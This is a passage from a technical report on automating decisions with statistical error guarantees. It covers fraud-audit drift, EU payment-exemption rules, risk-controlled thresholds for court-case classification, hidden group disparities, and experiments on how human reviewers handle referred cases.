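|---|---|---|---|---|
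| 1 | 3 | 0.015 | 3,523 | 3,523 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.020 | 3,744 | 1,248 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.035 | 4,608 | 512 |
| 17 | 11 | 0.055 | 6,656 | 392 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.075 | 11,982 | 480 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.100 | impossible | impossible |

A team that can do only 300 audits a period will never qualify, because its old evidence expires before it can gather enough. The team has to choose the window before it sees the errors. If it tries several windows and keeps one that happens to contain few frauds, the bound is no longer valid, just as a reactor operator can't submit the best of ten samples.

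### What a monitor of scores can miss

Monitoring the scores is cheaper and faster than auditing payments. Suppose a company receives 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Its software approves 95% of the legitimate payments and 20 of the 100 fraudulent ones. The table compares this starting point with three kinds of drift.

| What changes | Payments approved | Frauds among them | Error rate among approved payments |
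|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94,925 | 20 | 0.021% |
| Case mix: more payments of a kind that gets high scores | 85,000 | 18 | 0.021% |
| Base rate: twice as many frauds of the same kinds | 94,850 | 40 | 0.042% |
| Relation between score and outcome: fraudsters imitate ordinary purchases | 94,965 | 60 | 0.063% |

The change in case mix is easy to see, because almost 10,000 payments a day move out of the approve region. In this example it is also harmless to the approve region, since a given score still carries the same risk. (The mix could also change within the region, for instance if more payments scored just below the threshold, and the average error rate would then rise.)

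When the base rate doubles, so does the error rate, but the number of approved payments falls by only 75, and chance alone moves that number by about 70 from day to day. When fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases, the error rate triples and approved payments rise by 40. Monitoring only the scores has almost no chance of detecting either change quickly.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites earlier work explaining that, without outcomes, a monitor can detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes only if the inputs change as well. Monitoring scores doesn't remove this limitation, because scores are calculated from the inputs.

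Some monitors estimate the number of errors from the model's own probabilities. If 100 approved payments each have a fraud score of 0.002, the estimate is 0.2 frauds. This only works while the scores remain calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates become biased when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and typically make the model look better than it is. In the last row of the table, the estimate would stay near 20 frauds while the true number was 60.

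Monitoring scores is still useful for noticing sudden changes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* contrasts the abrupt drift that follows a change to a shopping platform with the gradual drift that occurs as fraudsters adapt. If a website redesign breaks one of the model's inputs, the scores may shift within an hour, long before any audit is complete. But normal-looking scores don't justify relying on an old audit for longer.

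### How much could the software automate?

The developers tested FCAC on three sets of past transactions. IEEE-CIS contains online purchases, ULB-Worldline contains two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++ contains Bitcoin transactions. They trained two types of model on the earliest part of the data and tested FCAC on the latest part. One was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The results below assume no drift.

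| Data set | Fraud rate in the test period | Limit for approved payments | Automated with XGBoost | Automated with logistic regression | Human review with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 3.7% | 2% | 84.4% | 35.6% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 6.3% | 2% | 81.3% | 36.4% | 43.1% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated payments. On ULB, analysts reviewed the 32.6% of payments outside the automated regions and audited a fifth of the automated ones. A company that estimates its review workload by subtracting the automated share from 100% would hire too few analysts.

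The choice of model matters because a weaker model gives low scores to more frauds, so the team must lower the approve threshold to stay within the same limit. The limit matters even more than the model. If it were 0.1% everywhere, the automated share with XGBoost would be 0% on IEEE-CIS and 3.4% on Elliptic++.

The random choice of which payments to audit also had a large effect. Across ten random draws, with the same payments and model, the automated share on ULB ranged from about 33% to 96%. Frauds are so rare in ULB that one or two in the audits can decide whether a region qualifies.

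Auditing more payments can reduce analysts' total workload. On IEEE-CIS, with results arriving after three days, analysts reviewed 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, a shortage of evidence kept more payments in the review zone, while at 30% the audits themselves took up most of the analysts' time.

FCAC's caution was not always worth the extra review. A simpler policy that set its thresholds once, on earlier data, automated 88.6% of ULB payments. Only 0.018% of the payments it approved were fraudulent, far below the 0.1% limit. FCAC lowered that rate to 0.014%, but analysts had to review 46.0% of all payments instead of 29.1%. The data cover only two days, which gives thresholds hardly any time to become outdated, so this comparison provides little evidence about long-term use.

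Once the developers allowed for drift, the automated share fell quickly. In the next table, drift is the assumed rise in the error rate per period, as a percentage of the risk limit.

| Assumed drift per period | IEEE-CIS automated | ULB automated | Elliptic++ automated | ULB configurations that could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% | 41.7% |
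| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column comes from a planning exercise. The developers combined four audit rates, four delays and three sizes of automated region into 48 configurations, and assumed that the audits would find no errors. At 5% drift, only one configuration could qualify.

The same percentage is a faster drift on ULB than on IEEE-CIS, because a period is an hour on ULB and a day on IEEE-CIS. A drift of 5% an hour would let the error rate rise by more than the limit within a day. The 2.1% shows that a strict limit leaves little room for evidence that arrives slowly, but because the assumed drift is harsh, it doesn't show that automation is generally impossible at a 0.1% limit.

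### Nobody knows the drift rate

The team has to choose L, and the result depends largely on that choice. On the e-commerce test day, the bound was 1.906%, which is 0.094 points below the limit. The audits were 15.2 days old on average, so a drift allowance of just over 0.006 points a day would have disqualified that threshold.

The developers tested what happens if a team gets L wrong. They simulated regions that the method should refuse because their error rate had risen to 5% above the limit. FCAC authorized these unsafe regions in up to 99.96% of simulations if the team assumed no drift, up to 61% if it assumed half the true drift, and 4% if it assumed the correct drift. Assuming one and a half times the true drift almost eliminated these mistakes, but it also cut the chance of authorizing a safe region from 29.5% to 1.2%.

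Past data gave little help in choosing L. When the developers tried to bound how much the error rate had risen from one period to the next, the typical bounds were 8 to 16 times the risk limit, because each period had too few audits to distinguish real changes from chance. A team can calculate the largest L at which a region would still qualify, but this doesn't show that fraud will change more slowly than L allows. Setting L to that value because it permits automation would make the test meaningless.

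The developers prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because old outcomes and today's scores are compatible with any current error rate unless something limits how fast the rate can change. The drift term therefore uses a guess about fraudsters to set the number of audits, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that guess.

A fourth data set, of a million artificial account applications, shows that no single value of L triggers a return to review in every data set. The developers had predicted that a drift of 10% a month would end all automation, but 99.2% of applications remained automated, probably because only about 1.3% of the test applications were fraudulent. With a limit of 2%, the software could approve almost everyone, and evidence one month old used up only a tenth of the limit.

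All these tests used simulated audits and delays, because the public data contain neither. The audits took the correct answer from the data set, so they couldn't contain an analyst's mistakes. The guarantee also limits the number of frauds, not the money lost. If 10,000 approved payments average €40 and one of them is a €400 fraud, the fraud rate is 0.01% by number and 0.1% by value.

### Withdrawing permission

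European law has a rule for withdrawing automation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment companies skip strong customer authentication for remote payments they judge low-risk. This authentication requires at least two elements, such as a password and a phone. A company can skip it for card payments up to €100 if its fraud rate, measured by value over 90 days, is at most 0.13%. The limit is 0.06% for payments up to €250 and 0.01% for payments up to €500. If the rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters, the company must stop using the exemption in that range of amounts. It can resume after one quarter within the limit.

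Under this rule, a company keeps its permission until its recorded fraud rate has been too high for half a year, though it must report the first breach immediately. Under FCAC, permission ends when the company can no longer show that fraud is low. The European rate also includes payments that customers authenticated. Suppose a fifth of the money is paid without authentication and has a fraud rate of 0.25%, while the rest has a rate of 0.05%. The overall rate is 0.09%, which meets the €100 limit, although the rate for unauthenticated payments is almost twice the permitted rate. Companies must record the two groups separately, so they could check for this.

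The EU is revising the law that this regulation supplements. MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the new texts on 5 May 2026. Most of the new rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

When the evidence no longer supports automation, a fraud team's best option depends on why the region failed. If the frauds lie near the upper edge of the approve region, the team can narrow it. Suppose the team listed two thresholds in advance, and 6,000 audits below the higher one find two frauds. Both frauds lie above the lower threshold, which leaves 4,800 audits and no frauds below it. If the two thresholds share the 5% chance of error, the bound is 0.120% for the wider region and 0.077% for the narrower one. With a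 limit of 0.1% and no drift allowance, the narrower region qualifies. But if the audits found no frauds and are simply too old, narrowing the region weakens the case for automation because it discards evidence.

In that case the team needs more audits, which reduce both the sampling uncertainty and the average age of the evidence once their results arrive. On Elliptic++, at an audit rate of 20%, the automated share fell from 75.3% when results were immediate to 42.4% when they took seven periods to arrive.

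If fraud has really increased, the team may have to change the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, mentions recalibration, redevelopment and overlays (adjustments to a model's output). Recalibration can correct the probabilities after a change in the base rate, but it leaves the order of the scores almost unchanged, so it can't separate honest purchases from frauds that now get the same scores. Separating them takes new inputs or a new model, and the team then has to check the new approve region against audited payments before relying on it.

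The last option is to send everything to analysts, which only works if the company has enough of them. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback without resources is not a control, and that staff must practise working without the software. On the e-commerce test day, analysts would have had to review 3,267 cases instead of 798. On ULB, they reviewed 46% of payments on average, but had to review all of them in at least 5% of periods.

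## A document-review system: what can be guaranteed about automated decisions

The fraud team's limits apply to the error rate among payments that software approves or blocks. Many other developers divide the errors by all cases, including those that people reviewed, which gives a lower error rate but a weaker guarantee. In a recent test of software that sorts legal cases, the choice of measure determines which system appears safer.

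### A thousand human-rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tests software that either gives an answer or sends the case to a lawyer. The test uses 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case consists of fact paragraphs, about 20 to 25 on average, and a label for whether the Court found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The paragraphs come from finished judgments, so the task may be easier than predicting an outcome from the parties' filings.

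The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 89.8% of the time.

| Accuracy target | System | Automated share | Accuracy on automated cases | Automated errors as a share of all cases | Share of would-be errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | untuned | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 72.1% |
| 95% | tuned | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 96.3% |
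| 90% | tuned | 19.6% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

Errors that escaped review made up 0.5% of all cases, although the paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of errors that escaped. The system caught 96.3% of the errors, so about 3.7% escaped.

On the cases it automated, the untuned system was less accurate than the program that always answers "violation". The tuned system was much better, with an error rate of 3.2% instead of 10.2%, but it left 86% of the cases to lawyers. (Always answering "violation" would also get every other case wrong, which is why Saka set separate thresholds for the two answers.)

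These figures for the full set come entirely from a model that counts words, which is much cheaper than a language model. Saka had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, score only 200 cases, half with a violation and half without.

### One case through the pipeline

The low-compute model scores each paragraph based on its words and two-word phrases. It learned from 9,000 earlier cases, in which every paragraph had the same label as its case, even if the paragraph only gave the applicant's date of birth. A second program combines the paragraph scores into one probability for the case.

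This combining step can do a lot of damage. Saka follows a real case in which the national courts rejected a man's paternity claim as too late, without considering his reasons or the child's interests. Claude read the nine paragraphs and scored them between 0.56 and 0.97, so all of them leaned towards a violation, which the Court did find. Their simple average is 0.79. The pipeline's Bayesian formula instead starts from the base rate b = 0.898 and multiplies the odds by a ratio for each paragraph score p:

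odds = b/(1 − b) × ∏ [p/(1 − p)] / [b/(1 − b)].

The starting odds are 8.8 to 1 in favor of a violation. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of 2.3 to 1. The ratio 2.3/8.8 is 0.27, which is below 1, so the formula treats the paragraph as evidence against a violation. After all nine paragraphs, the probability of a violation is 0.12.

The formula also treats overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence. If the base rate had been 50%, the same nine scores would have given odds of about 5 million to 1 in favour of a violation. Saka corrects for this by raising the combined ratio to the power 1/√K, where K is the number of paragraphs. With nine paragraphs, this is a cube root, which turns a ratio of 0.0156 into 0.25. The odds become 8.8 × 0.25 = 2.2, and the probability is 0.69.

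Saka dropped another combining rule, Dempster–Shafer fusion. To allow for ambiguous evidence, this rule can assign part of each paragraph's weight to "don't know", but that part shrinks with every paragraph added. Suppose each of 20 paragraphs gives 0.45 to a violation, 0.30 to no violation and 0.25 to "don't know". Combining them puts more than 99% of the weight on a violation. On the 1,000 cases the rule's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, and when it gave a definite answer it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. If most of those answers were "no violation", blind guessing would have done even worse, because only about 10% of cases have that outcome.

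The next step is to recalibrate the scores. Temperature scaling does this by dividing each score's log-odds by the same number, chosen using past cases. If that number is 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

Saka then proposes a chain of models but does not test it. The cheap model would score every case and decide the clear ones. A language model would read only the uncertain ones, and a lawyer would decide those that remained uncertain. The paternity case, at 0.69, would go to the lawyer.

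The chain is a response to an objection about cost. If a language model costs €1 per case and a lawyer's review costs €200, the model pays for itself if it can safely settle more than one in 200 of the cases it reads. But it might not settle many. On the 200-case sample, only 2% of cases could be automated at 95% accuracy using Claude's overall probability, compared with 42% using the cheap model and the combining formulas. These shares are somewhat optimistic because Saka recalibrated the scores on the same cases.

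The language model's threshold must also be set on the cases that the cheap model passes to it. Suppose the language model is confident about 500 of 1,000 past cases and wrong about 20 of them, or 4%. If the cheap model has already settled 300 of those 500, including only 3 of the 20 that the language model got wrong, the language model decides the other 200 and gets 17 wrong, or 8.5%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe this problem in a system that tries several thresholds in turn. They calibrate each threshold on the cases left over from the earlier ones. For the proof to hold exactly, each stage needs its own calibration data, so a longer chain leaves less data for each stage.

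### How risk control picks a threshold

Saka set the thresholds by risk control, which means choosing them so that a statistical bound on the error rate stays below a target. In outline, a firm would:

1. list candidate thresholds in advance;
2. count the automated cases and the errors among them at each threshold, using cases with known outcomes;
3. calculate an upper bound on each error rate;
4. keep the threshold with the largest automated share whose bound meets the target.

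Suppose a firm has 1,000 documents that lawyers have already checked, five candidate thresholds and a 5% target. The bounds below are the Clopper–Pearson bounds from the fraud example.

| Documents automated | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
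| 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 800 | 52 | 6.5% | 8.1% | 8.8% |

A firm that looked only at observed error rates would automate 700 documents. At 95% confidence, the bound allows 600.

But the 95% applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. A firm that tries five has to correct for the chance that a bad one passes by luck, as the fraud team did with its 40. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate is too high, and the firm accepts the threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis. The procedure corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of accepting even one bad threshold stays below, say, 5%.

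The simplest correction, which the fraud team used, divides the 5% equally. With five thresholds, each bound needs 99% confidence, and the firm can automate only 400 documents. The firm can avoid this loss by fixing the order of the tests in advance, starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the firm makes a mistake only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes. In the example, the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the firm can automate 600 documents.

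The choice of bound can matter as much as the correction. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) presents the procedure with a simple p-value, exp(−2m(α − r)²), where m is the number of cases, α the target and r the observed error rate. For the 600 automated documents, this formula gives 0.72, which is no evidence that the error rate is below 5%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 0.03. The results differ because the formula allows for much more random variation than rare errors have. The paper also gives a sharper version of the formula.

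Several systems try many thresholds without fully correcting for the number they try. Saka describes a search over a grid of thresholds with a 95% bound and no correction for the size of the grid. Salem and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among groups of cases, but not among the 100 thresholds they try within each group. In both systems, the real confidence may be lower than stated. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the loss of confidence is smaller than it would be with 100 separate data sets.

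Saka checked the guarantee by splitting the 1,000 cases in half 200 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The error rate for violations, the common class, exceeded the 5% limit in 1.5% of splits, within the permitted 5% of splits. The error rate for cases without a violation exceeded the limit in 46% of splits.

Saka attributes the 46% to the small number of such cases. However, a valid bound widens when data are scarce, so the software should automate fewer cases, not exceed the promised error limit more often. As in the reactor example, supporting a 5% limit requires at least 59 cases, even with no errors. There are only about 102 cases without a violation, or 51 in each half, so a valid procedure would have automated none of them. The test itself may explain part of the 46%. If a test half had 20 automated cases of this class and the true error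 rate were 3%, it would contain at least one error 46% of the time, and one error in 20 is already 5%.

### Errors per case and errors per automated case

Suppose a firm automates the review of 500 of its 1,000 documents, and the software gets 40 wrong. Those errors are 4% of all documents (the marginal error rate) but 8% of the automated ones (the conditional error rate). A client whose document the software handled will care about the 8%, while an insurer that covers the firm's total losses may reasonably care about the 4%.

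A firm can lower the marginal rate just by automating less, even if its automated answers get worse. This happened in Saka's comparison on the 200 cases:

| System | Automated share | Automated errors / all cases | Automated errors / automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Claude with the combining formulas | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
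| GPT-5.5 with the combining formulas | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |

With the combining formulas, fewer errors escaped because the system automated less than half as many cases. Its error rate on the cases it did automate was higher, as the last column shows (errors divided by the automated share). Saka concludes from the drop in escaped errors that the formulas make a language model safer, but the higher error rate suggests the opposite.

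*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) presents a method for each guarantee. Its framework, SCoRE, also covers errors of different sizes, so a firm could count a serious mistake more heavily than a minor one.

For the marginal guarantee, the rule is a matter of counting. Take n past cases with known outcomes and rank them by how risky they look. Automate a new case if

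(1 + errors among past cases that look at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule adds 1 to count the new case as an error, since nobody knows its outcome yet. With 999 past cases and a 4% limit, the rule allows up to 39 errors. If those 39 errors are spread over the safest 500 past cases, the software automates about half of all new cases and is wrong on about 8% of them. Bai and Jin acknowledge that a system can meet this guarantee by automating a few rather risky cases. They recommend the guarantee for settings where the total number of errors allowed is fixed.

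The conditional guarantee, which limits the error rate among automated documents, is harder to give. A stricter threshold never adds automated errors, but it can raise the error rate. If tightening the threshold takes a firm from 100 automated documents with 4 errors to 50 with 3, the rate rises from 4% to 6%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the denominator of this rate, the number of automated cases, is itself random, and that most earlier conformal methods avoid the problem by bounding the overall loss.

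SCoRE handles this by deciding on a batch of new cases together. It gives each case an e-value, a number built so that its product with the case's error averages at most 1. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the answer is right. To automate k cases out of 100 with a 5% limit, each must have an e-value of at least 100/(0.05 × k). This threshold is 40 for 50 cases and 200 for 10. SCoRE chooses the largest k for which at least k cases meet the threshold.

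This guarantee counts a batch with no automated cases as having an error rate of zero. If the software automates nothing in half of the batches and is wrong on 10% of automated cases in the others, the average error rate across all batches is 5%. This doesn't affect a firm that automates at least one case in every batch.

Both SCoRE guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets, as do the conformal limits in the reactor example. *Learn then Test* gives a high probability that the threshold a firm has chosen is good. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that guarantees on average usually let a system operate closer to its limit. A firm that draws only one calibration set may still prefer a high-probability guarantee.

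Some conditional guarantees apply to a set of possible answers rather than a single one. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) first choose which cases to accept, then give each accepted case a set of possible labels. The guarantee limits how often the set misses the right label. In their test on photographs of ten kinds of object, with 70% of images accepted and a 10% limit, the sets contained about 2.4 labels on average. For retinal scans with five grades of disease, they contained about 2.6. A court case has only two possible outcomes here, so a set with both always includes the right one but doesn't show which it is.

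Xu and colleagues' reusable version calculates an upper bound on the errors and a lower bound on the accepted share, then divides the first by the second. With 10,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, this would require an observed error rate of at most 7.9%, even if the designer tried only one pair of thresholds. They report an error rate of 9.6%, so their experiment seems to have used a milder correction than their proof. They also state that their main theorem doesn't cover a practical search for thresholds that give smaller sets, and that referred cases have no guarantee.

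Researchers sometimes prove a limit on failures across all tasks but describe it as a limit on failures among accepted tasks. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use *Learn then Test* to decide when a model should decline a programming task. Their formula counts a declined task as zero risk and averages over all tasks. They then say that the risk of failure on an accepted task is below the limit. But a model that accepted a fifth of the tasks and failed on half of those would satisfy the formula with a 10% limit, because it would have failed on only 10% of all tasks.

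### Groups hidden in an average

Even a conditional guarantee can hold while the software works badly for one group of people. Suppose a firm's model reads 900 documents in English and 100 translations, and is wrong on 5% of the English documents and 20% of the translations. The firm then refers the 300 documents with the least confident answers.

| Documents | Error rate before referral | Automated | Errors among them | Error rate after referral |
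|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 650 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Translated | 20% | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All | 6.5% | 700 | 17 | 2.4% |

The overall rate looks excellent, but the automated decisions about translations are now less accurate than before. The model was often confident when it was wrong about translations, so referral removed 42 of its 80 correct answers and only 8 of its 20 errors.

Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that average accuracy generally improves when a model declines its least confident cases, so the system can appear to work well unless somebody checks each group. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), disparities between groups grow when models rely on spurious correlations, such as when they classify a bird by its background.

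*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that the overall error rate in detecting toxic comments fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model decided only its most confident 70% of comments. In the subgroup labelled "white", however, the error rate stayed at 14% or more with every training method and at every automated share. The overall rate barely reflects these errors because, at 0.75%, that subgroup can make up at most about one in 19 of the automated comments. Referring the remaining comments did close the gaps for the subgroups labelled "Muslim", "female" and "male".

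Members of a badly served group may also wait longer for a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that models are more uncertain about under-represented groups, so more of their cases go to review. Whether this harms or helps them depends partly on the reviewers, who also make mistakes.

Jones and colleagues found that referral can work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group. They used a training method called Group DRO, which focuses on the worst-served group. In the toxicity study, however, the model's confidence no longer matched its correctness after Group DRO training, and the error rate rose as the model referred more comments. Equal accuracy is not enough if the training method makes the confidence scores unreliable.

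The other remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues tested this on three small language models answering multiple-choice questions, with an error limit of 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single threshold led to errors above the limit in up to 47% of trials. With thresholds set by subject and difficulty, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of school science questions. However, the share of questions answered automatically fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, the method usually allowed no automated answers.

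Guarantees for separate groups are harder to support largely because they divide the data. Salem and colleagues consider a group only if it has at least 30 calibration cases, but a guarantee can require more. If five groups equally split a 5% chance that any of their guarantees is wrong, each needs 44 automated cases without a mistake to support a 10% limit on its error rate. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image models, reports a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 images from that group. Even with no errors in 25 images, the study's 95% interval would extend to about 13%.

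A court system would need far more data. Suppose it sets a 5% limit for each of 20 countries and divides the permitted chance of error equally among them. Each country then needs 117 automated cases without a mistake, or 2,340 in total. Saka's system automated 14% of cases, and at that share the court system would need about 16,700 cases with known outcomes, but Saka had 1,000. Saka also warns that referral can shift errors between groups of applicants. One of the data sources records applicants' age and gender and the country involved, so researchers could at least look for large differences between groups.

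Group thresholds also protect only the groups someone thought to list. In the translated-documents example, a firm that set separate thresholds for contracts and letters would have missed the problem.

### Ranking and calibration

A better model could reduce the price of all these guarantees. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on a share a of all cases and automates a share c, the ideal accuracy is

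- 100% if c ≤ a;
- a/c if c > a.

Saka's figures imply that the model would have been right on about 86% of cases if it had answered them all. It automated 14% of cases, but with an ideal ranking it could have automated 86% without an error, or about 90% at the 95% target.

No real system could close that gap completely. Rabanser and Papernot divide it into five sources:

- outcomes that the inputs can't determine;
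- a model too simple to fit the true pattern;
- a ranking that puts some wrong answers ahead of right ones;
- chance in a limited sample;
- practical faults such as incomplete training or a change in the population.

The first sets a limit that no ranking can overcome, and it may be large in court cases because judges can disagree about the same facts.

Recalibration leaves the ranking almost unchanged, as it did with the fraud scores, so a system that automates its most confident answers will choose nearly the same ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on a set of images with 100 categories. Temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two categories, it can reorder some cases and so affect the gap slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which answers ranked highest.

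Recalibration seems to have contributed little to the results of Saka's tuned system. Risk control sets each threshold from observed errors, so if recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, the same cases are selected with a different threshold. But the change to the combining formula weakened the evidence more in long cases than in short ones, which reordered the cases and raised AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.81.

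Calibration still matters when a firm sets its threshold from costs, as in the lending example, but some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so the system can no longer rank the cases in that range by risk.

As with the two mammography products, AUROC is a poor guide to how much a firm can automate. On Saka's 200 cases, Claude alone and the cheap model with the combining formulas both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the shares of cases they automated at 95% accuracy differed widely.

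Rabanser and Papernot describe a way to check whether a ranking can be improved. The firm trains a second model to predict where the first one is wrong. If the second model predicts the errors better than the first model's confidence scores, the firm could use the second model's predictions to decide which cases to refer. Most of their evidence comes from images and artificial data, and they count all errors equally, so a law firm would have to repeat the check using its own documents and costs.

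## Experiments with reviewers: how people handle referred cases

Predicting a model's errors helps a firm choose which cases to refer, but reviewers must then decide those cases correctly. Most of the calculations so far assume either that they do or that they judge the cases as they would without software. Researchers have tested these assumptions on pathologists, hospital clinicians and people looking for animals in photographs.

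### Slides that are hard for everyone

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists in France to grade 115 slides of larynx tissue as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. (Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can turn into cancer.) Each pathologist graded every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with software that displayed a predicted grade and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. The software graded every slide instead of referring some to a person, but the low-confidence slides are the ones a tolerance band would refer.

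The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two pathologists each call 30 of 100 slides cancerous and agree on 86 slides. They would agree on 58% of slides by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.67. The study used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close.

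| Software's confidence | Kappa without software | Kappa with software |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.731 | 0.809 |
| Low | 0.522 | 0.533 |

The improvement on low-confidence slides is small enough to be due to chance. Pathologists working alone also did worse on these slides (first column), so a band that refers low-confidence slides sends pathologists the cases they find hardest.

Two pathologists who copy the same wrong predictions have a kappa of 1, so high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues discuss the values in the table as agreement between pathologists, but the values fit better with each pathologist's agreement with the reference diagnoses. Over all slides, agreement with the reference diagnoses rose from about 0.68 to 0.73, while agreement between pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The second increase is larger, as we would expect if pathologists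 were partly converging on the software's answers, right or wrong.

The software missed 6 of the 39 cancers, all with low confidence, so a band would have flagged every one. But a flag would not have been enough, because the eight pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of their 48 readings of these six slides with the software's answer on the screen. The software seems to have caused only about five of these misses, since the same pathologists had recognised those cancers when working alone. In the other 14 or so, they apparently missed the cancer both times.

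Overall, pathologists still found more of the cancers with the software (88.8%) than without it (82.7%). But the less experienced pathologists tended to ignore the low-confidence label, and Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making low-confidence predictions more noticeable, for example with a pop-up alert. A hospital could also hide the prediction on such slides.

### What to tell the reviewer

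An earlier experiment tested whether hiding the prediction works. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) recruited 198 people online to look for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. The photographs came from motion-triggered cameras, and most such photographs are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right about half of them and wrong about the rest.

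Each photograph came with one of four messages. The message said that the model had deferred, gave the model's prediction, did both or did neither. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each message. The table shows the share of correct answers. The two figures for messages that included the prediction are calculated from averages in the paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
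| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues think this message made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people looked.

Showing predictions did harm because wrong ones lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. When deferral was not mentioned, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Showing predictions would therefore help only if the model were correct on more than 63% of the deferred pictures, since 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63. In the full data, it was correct on 57.7% of them. A designer could do the same calculation for another system, but would have to measure both effects again because reviewers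 may rely more or less on a different model.

The experiment also shows that a reviewer's general record is a poor predictor of performance on referred cases. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of ordinary Serengeti pictures correctly, but accuracy in the experiment was about 60%. The participants were different people, and half of their pictures were ones the model had got wrong, but the drop is still too large for a designer to ignore.

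### When silence looks like a "no"

Later findings on the effect of telling people about a deferral were less reassuring. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition is treated differently.

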